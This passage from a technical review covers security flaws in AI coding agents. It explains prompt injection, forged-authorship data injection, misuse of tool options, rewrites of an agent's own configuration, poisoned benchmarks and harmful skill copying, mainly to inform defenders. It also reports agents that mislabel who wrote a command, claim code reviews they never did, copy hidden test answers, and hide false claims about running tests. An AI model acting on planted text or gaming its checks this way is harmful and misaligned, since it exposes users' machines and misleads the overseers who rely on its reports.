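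PandasAI's maintainers later offered an extension that runs the generated code in a sandboxed container. NVIDIA concluded that code from a model deserves no more trust than the text that influenced it. This applies to any coding agent with a shell tool.

### How much does the model have to be persuaded?

An attacker can exploit the Evolver flaws without manipulating the model, but the find_file attack works only if the model follows instructions from a web page when it should only read them.

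An earlier flaw in CAI falls between these cases. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026), an attacker leaves fake login details where a security agent is likely to find them. The agent tries them, as its work requires, and its tool for logging in to other machines puts them into a command on the host, where they become part of the command's syntax. The model does not follow a hidden instruction at any point.

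A team that tests its agent only by measuring how often planted instructions mislead the model will miss flaws like Evolver's, which are in ordinary code. Reviewers can find these flaws by tracing where outside text enters a command, and automated tools that analyse source code can find some of them too.

Better model training can reduce the attacks that do need to persuade the model. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 conventional prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI released in December 2025. Only 0.2% succeeded, even without extra defences. However, these were existing attacks from a public benchmark, and attacks designed for a particular agent might succeed more often.

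### Forged authorship

The same agent did much worse when the planted text contained false information instead of instructions. Choi and colleagues call this attack Agent Data Injection. The model receives an issue comment as a record with fields such as the author's name, their role in the project and the body of the comment. GitHub fills in the name and role, so they are trustworthy, but a stranger can write anything in the body. Ordinary software uses strict rules to keep these fields apart, but a model has no such rules and can treat part of the body as a separate record by another author.

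To state the difference precisely, let I be the instructions to the agent, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's addition to U. In a conventional prompt injection, the model responds as if A belonged to the instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In Agent Data Injection, it responds as if A belonged to the trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

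The agent still carries out the user's task, so checking whether it has abandoned that task does not reveal the attack. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by asking Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to apply the fix that a project maintainer had recommended. The agents normally refused commands from unknown commenters, but a crafted comment led them to mistake the attacker's command for the maintainer's and run it. All three asked for approval by default, but the explanation they showed the user also attributed the attacker's comment to the maintainer.

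In another demonstration, the agents merged a harmful pull request without examining its code, because text in the description led the model to proceed as if it had already examined it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

In one test, Choi and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. When the data was in JSON, planted text made the models give the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. In another test, which simulated office work such as email and banking, 49.1% of 108 attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent. These figures show that the weakness is common, but they don't predict how often a current coding agent would fail, because all six models date from 2025 and the tasks did not involve programming.

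Most existing defences helped only partly. A classifier that looks for planted instructions caught none of the 108 attacks, which contained no such instructions. A system that restricts tool calls by written policies reduced the success rate to 22.2%. Adding a random code to every field name, so that an outsider can't imitate the names, reduced the rate to 28.7% and hardly affected the agent's normal work.

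One defence stopped every attack by labelling each piece of data with its origin, carrying that label over to everything derived from the data, and blocking actions that depend on untrusted sources. But with this defence, the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it.

The harness can block the forged maintainer's fix more simply by checking the account information from GitHub in ordinary code and giving the model only the comments that maintainers wrote. But the agent would then also miss bug reports from strangers, which are often the reason for reading the page.

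## How do running tests, managing files and searching a filesystem each add ways in?

Text planted by a stranger does damage only when a tool acts on it. In almost every task, a coding agent searches the project, edits files and runs the tests. Developers consider these jobs routine, so many harnesses let the agent do at least some of them without approval. All three can start programs that the developer didn't choose to run.

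### Running tests

A test is a program. To check that a function sorts a list correctly, a test runner executes code that calls the function and examines the result, and nothing prevents that code from doing other things. Whoever wrote the tests therefore chooses what runs on the machine of anyone who tests the project.

In some languages, the project's code runs even earlier. In Rust, the command "cargo test" first compiles the project, which can run a build script (a small program that prepares the compilation) and macros that generate more code. A repository with only harmless tests could therefore still run an attacker's code during compilation.

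CVE-2026-45311 is a flaw of this kind in CodeWhale, a terminal coding agent formerly called DeepSeek TUI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45311 Detail*, the agent's test tool ran cargo test without asking for the user's approval. This was deliberate, as a source code comment reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-45311* (2026) shows: "Tests are encouraged, so avoid gating them behind approval." The shell tool did require approval. According to Corgea's *DeepSeek TUI*, a user could open a harmful repository and end up running its code without approving anything.

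The agent still has to decide to run the tests, which it often does anyway. If it doesn't, an attacker who supplies a harmful test can also supply a request to run it, because many coding agents load an instruction file from the project folder. Developers use this file to describe their conventions. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them kept such files in the project. Seven put the contents into the model's prompt without notifying the user.

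OSV's *CVE-2026-45311* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a flaw. A developer who runs "cargo test" in a stranger's repository takes the same risk, and people don't usually call that a flaw in cargo. The better argument for calling it a flaw is that CodeWhale asked for approval before running shell commands but not before running tests, which can do anything a shell command can. A user who sees a prompt before each shell command will probably assume that nothing dangerous runs without one.

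Corgea suggests requiring approval for the test tool too, so that the user sees the command before it runs. This would give the user a chance to stop before testing a stranger's project, but the protection is limited because the command looks the same in harmless and harmful repositories. The difference is in files the user may never have opened. NVD lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.8.23 as affected, while Corgea links to the release page for 0.8.23, which may be the version with the fix. A later version is safer.

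### Searching

Even a filesystem search, which should only read, can start another program through one of find's options, as the flaw in CAI's find_file tool showed. In October 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported similar problems in three popular agent platforms, which it did not name because the vendors were still handling its reports. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* describes how its auditors achieved remote code execution (RCE), which lets an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's machine. They did so on all three platforms, each time with a single prompt and no human approval.

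Many agents keep a list of programs that may run without approval, such as find, grep and git. The harness checks the requested program's name against this list. It usually starts the program without a shell, which prevents command injection. But many harnesses don't check the hundreds of options these programs have.

One of the three platforms let the agent run unit tests freely. The auditors used a test command option that runs the tests through another program, so they didn't need harmful code in the repository.

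Another platform had tighter rules. It permitted only a few programs, filtered out well-known dangerous options and would not create a file without a person's approval. The auditors found two permitted programs whose options the platform did not check. A git command could write its output to a file, and a search program could start another program to process the files it searched. The auditors used git to create a file and the search program to run it.

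On the remaining platform, the model supplied only a search pattern and the harness built the command, a design Trail of Bits calls a facade. The harness put the pattern among the arguments without marking where the options ended, so the command treated a pattern that began with a dash as an option, just as wc does with a file named "-l".

The audit shows that these designs can fail, but not how often an outsider's attack would succeed. The auditors typed their prompts directly. They write that the same text also works when hidden in code comments, instruction files or logs, but they give no success rates, and a model may be less likely to follow instructions in a comment than instructions from its user. Three platforms are also too few to show how common the problem is.

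Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox first, because it isolates the agent's commands from the host even when a harmful option gets through. For developers who can't use one, it recommends a facade that never uses a shell and puts a double dash before any text from the model. The double dash would have helped on only one of the three platforms, because the model could write the options itself on the other two. Trail of Bits calls a list of safe programs without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". It advises developers who keep such a list anyway to make it very short and check it against public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse. The firm also advises developers to log every command and involve the user again when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

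Even a correctly built search brings in text from outsiders. Lee and colleagues found that both file contents and folder listings could carry planted instructions into all eight agents, although some agents needed a user's action first. A folder listing contains only names, but an attacker who creates a file can put instructions in its name.

### Files that decide what runs later

Some files, such as build scripts and editor settings, contain commands that another program will run later. An agent that can change one of these files can cause a command to run without calling its shell tool.

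Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had this flaw. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), crafted instructions could make Kiro's file-writing tool change files that affect what the computer runs, such as the file that stores a project's tasks. Some of those tasks can start automatically when someone opens the folder, so a command the agent wrote there could run days later, when nobody is using the agent. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11.

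Researchers at Intezer and Kodem Security found a related flaw that let Kiro rewrite its own tool configuration. Kiro can load extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs called MCP servers. A configuration file in the user's home folder lists these servers and the command that starts each one. When the file changes, Kiro reloads it and runs those commands. Fishbein (2026) explains in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* that the agent could write to this file without approval, although Kiro protected some other files.

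In the researchers' demonstration, the user asked Kiro to fetch a web page and follow its instructions, and approved the fetch. The page looked like ordinary documentation but contained text too small and pale for a person to see. Kiro followed the hidden text by adding a server to its configuration and starting it with the user's permissions. Sometimes a pop-up for approving the changed configuration appeared, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered.

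The attack succeeded within one or two attempts in the researchers' tests, but their prompt told Kiro to follow the page's instructions, which probably made the attack easier than a plain request for a summary would have. In *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*, Smith adds that viewing the page in a normal browser would not have triggered the attack, and that there were no public reports of its use against real users.

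Some accounts confuse the two Kiro flaws. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026) assigns CVE-2026-10591 to the configuration flaw, but AWS uses that number for the flaw Cymulate worked on. Fishbein, who worked on the configuration flaw, writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for it. Companies often use CVE numbers to find software to update, so a flaw without one is easy to miss. In this case, an update for one flaw probably covers the other. The researchers reported theirs on 11 February 2026, AWS told them on 3 April that the latest release contained a fix, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130.

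Kiro had a similar problem at release. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes tests from that day in which the agent could add a server to a configuration file inside the project, or add shell commands to the list of those that run without approval. The later attack used the configuration file in the home folder instead. A harness that protects files by name doesn't protect any file missing from its list. Hermes Agent's list left out the file that stores credentials, according to VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.16.0 &lt; 0.17.0 Credential Store Overwrite via File-Write Tool*.

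A stricter rule would confine the write tool to the project folder. This would have protected the configuration file in the home folder, but not the editor's task file, which is inside the project. Build scripts and tests are there too, and a coding agent has to be able to edit them.

### Folders that run code when opened

Sometimes the attacker's files are already in the project folder, so the agent doesn't need to write anything. Every git repository has a hidden folder that holds its history and a file of local settings. Some of these settings name a program for git to run, for example to detect changed files more quickly, so anyone who can edit the settings file can choose a program for git to run.

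Hermes Agent runs git in the background to tell the model about the state of the project. In versions 0.18.2 to 0.21.0, a flaw (CVE-2026-71963) made git follow whatever settings came with the folder, including any that ran a command. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* explains that these background calls happen before the first prompt, tool call or approval, so caution by the model or the user would not help. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* instead says the command runs once the user has sent any message, but in both accounts it runs without the user's approval.

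The attack depends on how the folder arrived. Git's normal "clone" command does not copy the local settings file, so cloning a stranger's public project does not expose a developer to this flaw. A ZIP archive, a synchronised folder or a USB stick, however, can include the hidden folder and its settings. VulnCheck's severity score of 8.6 out of 10 describes a bad case, as does the score for Evolver's curl flaw.

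The developers could not fix this by turning off one setting, because git can also start programs through its hooks, credential helpers, text editor and tools for displaying differences. The fix overrides these settings whenever Hermes runs git in the background and adds two protections for commands that show differences, because either one alone left a gap. HOL reports that the developers tested ten ways of triggering the flaw and blocked them all. They merged the fix on 2 September 2026, but version 0.21.0 does not include it.

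Other agents had the same weakness. Grith, a security vendor, reports that Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found eight such flaws across seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Four were still unpatched when he published on 1 September.

Git settings are only one way that opening a folder can run code. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, in which opening a crafted project was enough to run code. In August 2026, AWS disclosed another flaw, in Kiro for Windows, which could find a program planted in the project folder before it found the system's own copy (*CVE-2026-18656 &amp; CVE-2026-18657*, 2026). *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an older flaw in Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the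 project.

### Why tools that are safe alone become dangerous together

An agent that can write files and run tests can do almost everything it could with a shell, because it can write a command into a test and then run the test. This is true even if the file tool can't run files and the test tool runs only tests already in the project, though each tool is arguably fairly safe on its own. The tighter platform in the Trail of Bits audit failed in this way, since the attack needed both git and the search program.

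Attackers can also combine an agent's tools to steal data. Lee and colleagues cite a flaw in Cursor where text in a public issue led the agent to read private key files and send them over the web. Reading local files and making web requests are ordinary parts of programming, but an agent that can do both can leak whatever it can read.

Lee and colleagues found 15 security issues across eight agents and combined them into complete attacks. They ran commands of their choice on five agents in their default settings and stole data from outside the project on four of those five, all without the user's approval. They withheld the agents' names while vendors worked on fixes, so readers can't check which attacks still work. The study also includes attackers who control files in the project, which gives them more power than a stranger who can only post a comment.

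A simple count shows how quickly the combinations grow. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent reads text from six sources an outsider can influence: web pages, issue comments, file contents, folder listings, project instruction files and the descriptions of outside tools. Suppose it also has five tools that can run code: a shell, a test runner, a search program, git and a launcher for MCP servers. Text from any source might influence the use of any tool, so the defender has

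6 × 5 = 30

pairs to secure. One more tool that can run code adds six pairs, and one more source adds five to the original thirty.

Six sources is a realistic number, since Lee and colleagues compared ten kinds of source and found that the eight agents were open to between four and nine of them, with a median of six. Six sources and five tools that run code give 30 direct routes, but there are more if the agent can also write files. With two writing tools, an attacker could go from each source through either writing tool to each of the five tools that run code, which adds 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 longer routes.

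A sandbox around all five tools covers many attack routes at once, wherever the attacker's text came from, so a defender doesn't need a separate check for each one. But it has to cover everything that runs, including git commands that the harness starts in the background. Confining only the model's shell commands would not have protected against the flaw in Hermes Agent.

### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

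Pwn2Own is a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, in which security researchers attack widely used products for prize money, using flaws the vendors don't yet know about. The Berlin contest, held from 14 to 16 May 2026, included a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as the targets. The organisers wanted to find out how secure the most popular AI programming tools are (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

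Under the rules, an attack counted as a real break-in only if it began with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, that the agent encountered during a common programming task. The contestant then had to run code of their choice and act outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. The agents ran in their default configuration, with any default sandbox features on and without the modes that skip permission checks.

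The rules also excluded persuading the model to produce forbidden text, unless the attack crossed a security boundary. They excluded flaws in extensions that don't come with the product, too. Contestants could use read-only tools and exploit flaws in the ordinary programs an agent relies on, so the kinds of search and git flaws that Trail of Bits found could qualify.

Another rule excluded the "exploitation of intended functionality". CodeWhale wasn't a target, but under this rule the judges might have rejected an attack on its test tool, because the programmers had intended the tool to run tests without approval. The result for a developer who opens a harmful repository would be the same whether or not the judges accepted the attack.

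*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists three attacks on Codex and one on Claude Code on the first day. Including the results Childs published for the second and third days, the category had 11 attempts. A "collision" in the table is an attack that worked on stage but used a flaw somebody had already reported.

| Product | Attempts | Full wins | Collisions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
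| Claude Code | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Trend Micro, 2026) counts four teams that targeted Claude Code, but it seems to include one whose target Childs lists as Claude Desktop.

Ten of the 11 attacks worked on stage, showing that skilled researchers could break out of all three products in their default settings. That success rate doesn't represent typical attackers, because contestants prepare their attacks in advance, have little reason to enter without one that works, and had up to three attempts of ten minutes each.

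Claude Code's four collisions were still successful attacks, and Anthropic already knew about at least one of the flaws but had not yet fixed it in the version attacked. A known flaw that attackers can still exploit is as dangerous to users as a new one. But when several teams find the same flaws, there may be only a limited number of easy ones, and fixing those could make the next attack noticeably harder. Four attempts are too few to be confident of this.

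The prizes for the category came to $205,000, out of $1,298,250 for the whole contest. The top prize for a coding agent was $40,000, compared with $175,000 for escaping Chrome's sandbox. The gap suggests that the organisers expected the agents to be easier to break, though prizes also reflect their priorities.

Trend Micro has not published details of the flaws, to give vendors time to fix them, so outsiders can't tell how many involved tests, searches or file changes. A Trend Micro researcher who took part in some of the disclosures traces the problems in all three products to similar causes. Agents rely on common developer tools that have gained many powerful features over the years, and they ask users to accept risks that users may not be able to judge.

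## What changes when the attacked agent can rewrite itself?

Restarting an ordinary coding agent clears text planted by an attacker, but a self-improving agent may carry the text's effects into later sessions and versions. Those effects can persist even if the attacker deletes the text and never returns. They are also hard to distinguish from the agent's legitimate changes, because the agent wrote both.

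Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes Agent, which writes and revises its own skills. They report that all 40 persisted, but also that the agent's security scanner blocked one. These figures don't quite agree, but either way the scanner stopped almost none of the attacks that arrived through the agent's own learning.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers knew long before AI agents that a tool can pass a flaw on to its successors. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Developers usually build each new version of a compiler with the previous one.

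As Roesner and Kohno retell Thompson's argument, the attacker makes two changes to the compiler. The first inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler processes a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords at login. The second reinserts the first change whenever the compiler processes a compiler. The compiler's source code can then be clean, so people who read it find nothing wrong, but recompiling it still produces a compromised compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

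Like the compiler in Thompson's attack, a self-improving coding agent produces programs for other people and also produces its own next version. Thompson's attack works every time because a compiler follows fixed rules. An attack on an agent should be less reliable, because the agent's next version depends on what a language model happens to write. It should also be easier to find if someone checks, because an agent's stored tools and instructions are readable text, whereas Thompson's flaw was invisible in the source code.

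### A benchmark that teaches a bad habit

Roesner and Kohno try something similar on an agent, using poisoned benchmarks. Their attacker controls the tasks and the scoring but can't change the starting agent or its language model, which are both clean. Such an attacker might publish a new benchmark or spread an altered copy of a well-known one.

A poisoned benchmark makes the agent write insecure code elsewhere only if several things happen in order. The agent must first fail some tasks because it writes secure code. Those failures must lead it to store a change that produces insecure code, and the change must survive selection. The later version must then apply that change to ordinary work unrelated to the benchmark.

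Roesner and Kohno prepared five kinds of flaw:

- a missing check on who may see a record
- a function that runs outsiders' text as code
- a web request that checks only the first address in a chain of redirects
- a web request that skips certificate checks
- a backdoor that hands over every record when a request contains a certain keyword.

For each kind they wrote five poisoned tasks and five comparable clean ones. Before the full runs, they did cheaper trials with two models on a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a modified diagnosis prompt. They dropped the first three kinds after these trials. In some cases the model already wrote the flaw on the clean tasks, so the poisoned tasks could not teach it. More often the diagnosis step removed the flaw, for example by proposing a safe way to evaluate formulas. At most two in 40 of its proposals contained any of these three flaws, compared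 with ten or eleven for the certificate flaw and seven or nine for the backdoor.

The certificate flaw worked best. When a program fetches data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, it checks a certificate that proves it has reached the right server. A program that skips this check still works, but somebody who controls part of the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. In the poisoned tasks, the test servers used certificates that no recognised authority had issued, as some companies' internal servers do, so code that checked certificates properly failed the tests. The clean tasks differed only in that the certificates were valid.

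The full runs lasted 12 generations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, four for SICA and five for Hyperagents. Roesner and Kohno then gave an evolved agent from each run ten new tasks, three times each. Each task was to write code that fetches data from ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, without any hint of the flaw.

| Agent | Language model | Poisoned runs | Insecure solutions per run |
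|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt changed | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt changed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt changed | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 and 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 and 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 and 30 of 30 |

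Eight comparison runs on clean tasks produced no insecure solutions, so the models' normal behavior doesn't explain the result. In every successful run, the contaminated agent was also the one a user would have adopted.

The habit also carried over to tasks that looked quite different. Roesner and Kohno asked the contaminated agents to write larger functions that made a web request only incidentally, such as ones that install a package or fetch a user's picture. Between 10 and 15 of every 15 solutions skipped the certificate check, and most of them otherwise worked correctly.

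### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine. Its diagnosis prompt discourages fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the prompt never led the system to build a tool that writes the insecure code. Roesner and Kohno removed the instructions discouraging such fixes and encouraged the system to build tools that generate reusable code. After these changes, the attack succeeded, but only with Qwen3.5.

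That prompt was meant to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from specialising too narrowly in its benchmark, so the prompt's resistance to poisoning seems to have been accidental. The prompts in SICA and Hyperagents are more open-ended, and the attack didn't require changing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote secure code in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and insecure code in the other two systems. The harness therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show which part is responsible.

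Not every model passed the flaw on. With gpt-oss-120b, one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine created a tool that skipped certificate checks by default, but the agent never used it.

The backdoor mostly failed, and no agent reproduced it in later work when the poisoned tasks merely contained it. When the tests required it, one of two runs with Qwen3.5 on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine put it into 12 of 30 solutions, while SICA and Hyperagents stored nothing of the kind. A backdoor is custom code, and the models tended to treat it as a local convention. Skipping a certificate check, by contrast, is a familiar shortcut that appears in much public code. It also causes no visible failure on an ordinary task, so the tests still pass.

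Using these lessons, Roesner and Kohno built two more poisoned benchmarks. One taught agents to accept login tokens without verifying their signatures, which lets anyone forge them. After a single run on each system, the flaw appeared in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for SICA. The other was meant to teach agents an unsafe way to load configuration files, and it fully succeeded only on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. An attacker who understands why the certificate flaw worked can apparently find other flaws that work, but can't count on any particular one working.

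### Does further improvement remove the flaw?

A user who discovers the poisoned benchmark will naturally replace it and let the agent keep improving. To test whether this helps, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and continued its self-improvement on four different sets of tasks. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Tasks used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt changed | SICA | Hyperagents |
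|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean versions | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks didn't help because code that skips the certificate check passes a test with a valid certificate just as well as code that performs it. The security benchmark's failure is more worrying. Its added task didn't mention HTTPS, so about half the time the agent solved it without triggering the stored habit. The agent could then do better on that task while still writing insecure code elsewhere.

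Only the tasks designed for this flaw made a large difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA narrowed its instruction to fewer cases, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine added a secure tool but kept the insecure one. These results come from one agent per system and a few extra generations, so a longer run might have removed more. They still suggest that a defender needs to know what the flaw is before the agent can unlearn it. Restoring a clean earlier version, if one was kept, looks safer.

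### Reviewers under pressure from the score

SICA already has three reviewers, each a language model with a different prompt, that examine every proposed change before the agent adopts it. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three endorsed skipping certificate checks everywhere because it improved the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent described its unconditional rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the guidance, and the rule remained.

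Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer with explicit instructions to reject insecure changes. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the rule applied only to test environments, and half of the later solutions were insecure. In the next generation it rejected a similar proposal, and all the solutions were safe. The result is promising, but the trial was very small. The inconsistency suggests that a reviewer shouldn't weigh security against the benchmark score at all, and Roesner and Kohno propose a veto that ignores the score.

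Another test used function names that suggested a security purpose. With these names, all the contaminated agents verified login tokens, but a contaminated Hyperagents version still skipped the certificate check in a function called "secure_fetch".

Ordinary code analysis should work better against this flaw, because the agents wrote it openly into their tools and instructions. A subtler flaw would be harder to detect, though an attacker might also have more trouble teaching it to the agents.

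### A rising score is not a security check

Zhang and colleagues base the Darwin Gödel Machine partly on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is better at coding and therefore better at improving itself. This may be reasonable when nobody has tampered with the benchmark, but the score still doesn't measure safety. In the poisoned Darwin Gödel Machine runs, the agents that wrote secure code on ordinary tasks scored between 20% and 60% on the benchmark, while those that wrote insecure code scored 100%. These figures are coarse because there were only five tasks, each worth 20 points, but a system that selects by score would favor the insecure agents.

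A score can also be misleading when there is no attacker. Roesner and Kohno noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recovered the hidden tests and the reference solution from a project's git history. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents had both left them there by mistake. An agent that copies the answers gets a higher score without becoming better at programming. Roesner and Kohno fixed the problem before their main runs, and the Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the fix.

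Nobody had planted anything, either, when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its false claims about running tests.

### Harmful skills that the agent copies

Changing a stored skill is much easier than rewriting a harness. In many self-improving agents, the harness searches a library for skills that resemble the current task and shows them to the model, which may then use them as examples for a new skill. If the library accepts contributions from strangers, an attacker can supply some of those examples. Most security tools would look for the agent running the attacker's skill, so they could miss an attack in which the model only reads that skill while writing a new one.

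Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, put eight malicious skills into a library of 232 harmless ones. Each combined a plausible programming aid with harmful code, such as code that could steal credentials, and presented the harmful part as required boilerplate. The agents used the planted skills as templates for new ones without ever running the originals. They copied the harmful code along with the rest, then stored and ran the new skills.

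The six language models copied the harmful code in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 programming tasks. The rates were 18 to 32 percentage points lower with plainer versions of the same skills. Even without the boilerplate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 11.1% of tasks. The copied code nearly always ran and contacted a simulated attacker's server inside the test sandbox.

These rates partly reflect the set-up. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that involve programming tools and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each one. On a broader set of 500 tasks, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 41.8% to 25.8%. Their highest figure, 86.7%, comes from only 15 tasks with skill descriptions tailored to them, and plainer skills reached 46.7% on the same tasks. The results are convincing evidence that agents copy harmful code, but they don't show how often a typical user would encounter it.

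Wu and colleagues also ran the agents for five rounds, each time replacing half of the library with skills the agents had just written. They removed the attacker's eight skills after the first round. The infection persisted with three of the six models, and the rate rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, the rate immediately dropped to baseline.

The same arithmetic that describes an epidemic helps explain the difference. Let q be the number of times a harmful skill is likely to appear in the agent's search results in one round, c the chance that the agent copies it when it appears, and φ the share of new copies that remain in the library. Each harmful skill then leaves, on average,

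ρ = c × q × φ

harmful skills for the next round. As an invented example, if a skill appears four times, the agent copies it half the time and half of the copies remain, then ρ = 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1, and the infection holds steady. Above 1 it tends to grow, and below 1 it dies out.

So frequent copying doesn't necessarily keep an infection going. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied more readily than Gemma-4-31B, at 66.7% against 60.0%, but its new skills were so specific that later searches rarely found them. Gemma's were more general, and searches kept finding them. The formula is only a rough guide, though. With the values Wu and colleagues measured, it wrongly predicted that the infection would also persist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because that model's copies competed with each other for places in the search results.

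Checks on submitted skills performed poorly. A code scanner flagged all eight planted skills at first but only two after a small rewrite. A classifier for planted instructions flagged all eight, but also 47% of the library's harmless skills. A list of the planted skills' names caught none of the 275 copies the agents wrote, because the agents had renamed them.

Adding four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it not to copy code merely because a skill presents it as mandatory, worked much better. The rate fell to at most 1.8% in the main tests and 6.7% in the worst special case. This still relies on the model following an instruction. Wu and colleagues also propose a stricter rule that prevents later tasks from retrieving a new skill until a curator has signed it. That would stop copies from spreading, but the agent would have to wait for a person before learning from its own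 work.

### Teaching an agent through conversation

An attacker who can talk to the agent may not need to submit a skill. *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented conversations in which an assistant provided harmful help and a satisfied user asked it to remember the method. The agents processed these as ordinary experience. A separate model then checked in a new session whether the harmful skill had survived and affected the answers.

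The main tests ran AutoSkill, an agent that turns past conversations into skills, on GPT-4o-mini. Kim and colleagues used a three-stage attack with up to four attempts per stage. They planted a harmful skill in 43.5% of cases, made it more harmful in 54.6% and reinforced it in 49.9%. When they ran the planting stage alone, it succeeded in 51.6% of cases.

They then gave three attacked agents innocent-looking requests related to the stored skills. Harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 19.2% for AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% for Voyager and from 8.8% to 15.2% for ExpeL. The attack also made ExpeL less useful, as it refused 51.0% of requests afterward, up from 16.2%.

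This study measures harmful advice and behaviour, not code running on the host. An ordinary jailbreak, which persuades a model to ignore its safety training, produced more harmful answers from AutoSkill, at 33.6%, but a stored skill can affect later users who ask for nothing harmful. Two defensive prompts reduced harmful answers but increased refusals, and neither stopped the agent from storing harmful skills.

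### Can an agent learn unsafe habits without an attacker?

In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker wrote half of the tasks from which the agents learned, although the title suggests that practice alone is enough to make them unsafe. In one example, a user asks for a script that git will run automatically and that sends local settings files, which often contain secrets, to a team server. The user also asks the agent to save the script as the standard approach. Much later, somebody asks for the usual git scripts in a new copy of the project. This request is safe without the saved skill, but the agent follows the skill and sends the files to an outside address.

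Their benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Each sequence alternates nine harmful tasks with nine harmless ones, then ends with three more harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers cleared everything except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come from a skill. They tested four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods for learning skills.

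All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills. In the final session, 19 combinations retrieved an unsafe skill and 15 caused harm. Learning made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it made them complete more harmful tasks in 17. A developer who compared the methods only by usefulness would miss the increase in harmful tasks completed.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm depended on the attacker. In a separate test of two combinations, harm was 16.0% with no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5%, since neither involved harmful tasks, so the risk from harmless experience remains unclear. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Shao and colleagues in which agents became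 unsafe through unguided experience, so an attacker isn't always necessary. But Mao and colleagues' study is much better evidence of how far the harm from a few bad tasks can spread.

The defence SafeEvolve checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. It can remove unsafe steps or narrow a rule, but it can't add text. In tests on the agent OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed there also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version that first tests whether a repaired skill still works, the agent completed 52.0% of harmless tasks, and harm was 5.3%. It therefore seems possible to keep most of the safety gain while still letting the agent learn.

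### A toy calculation

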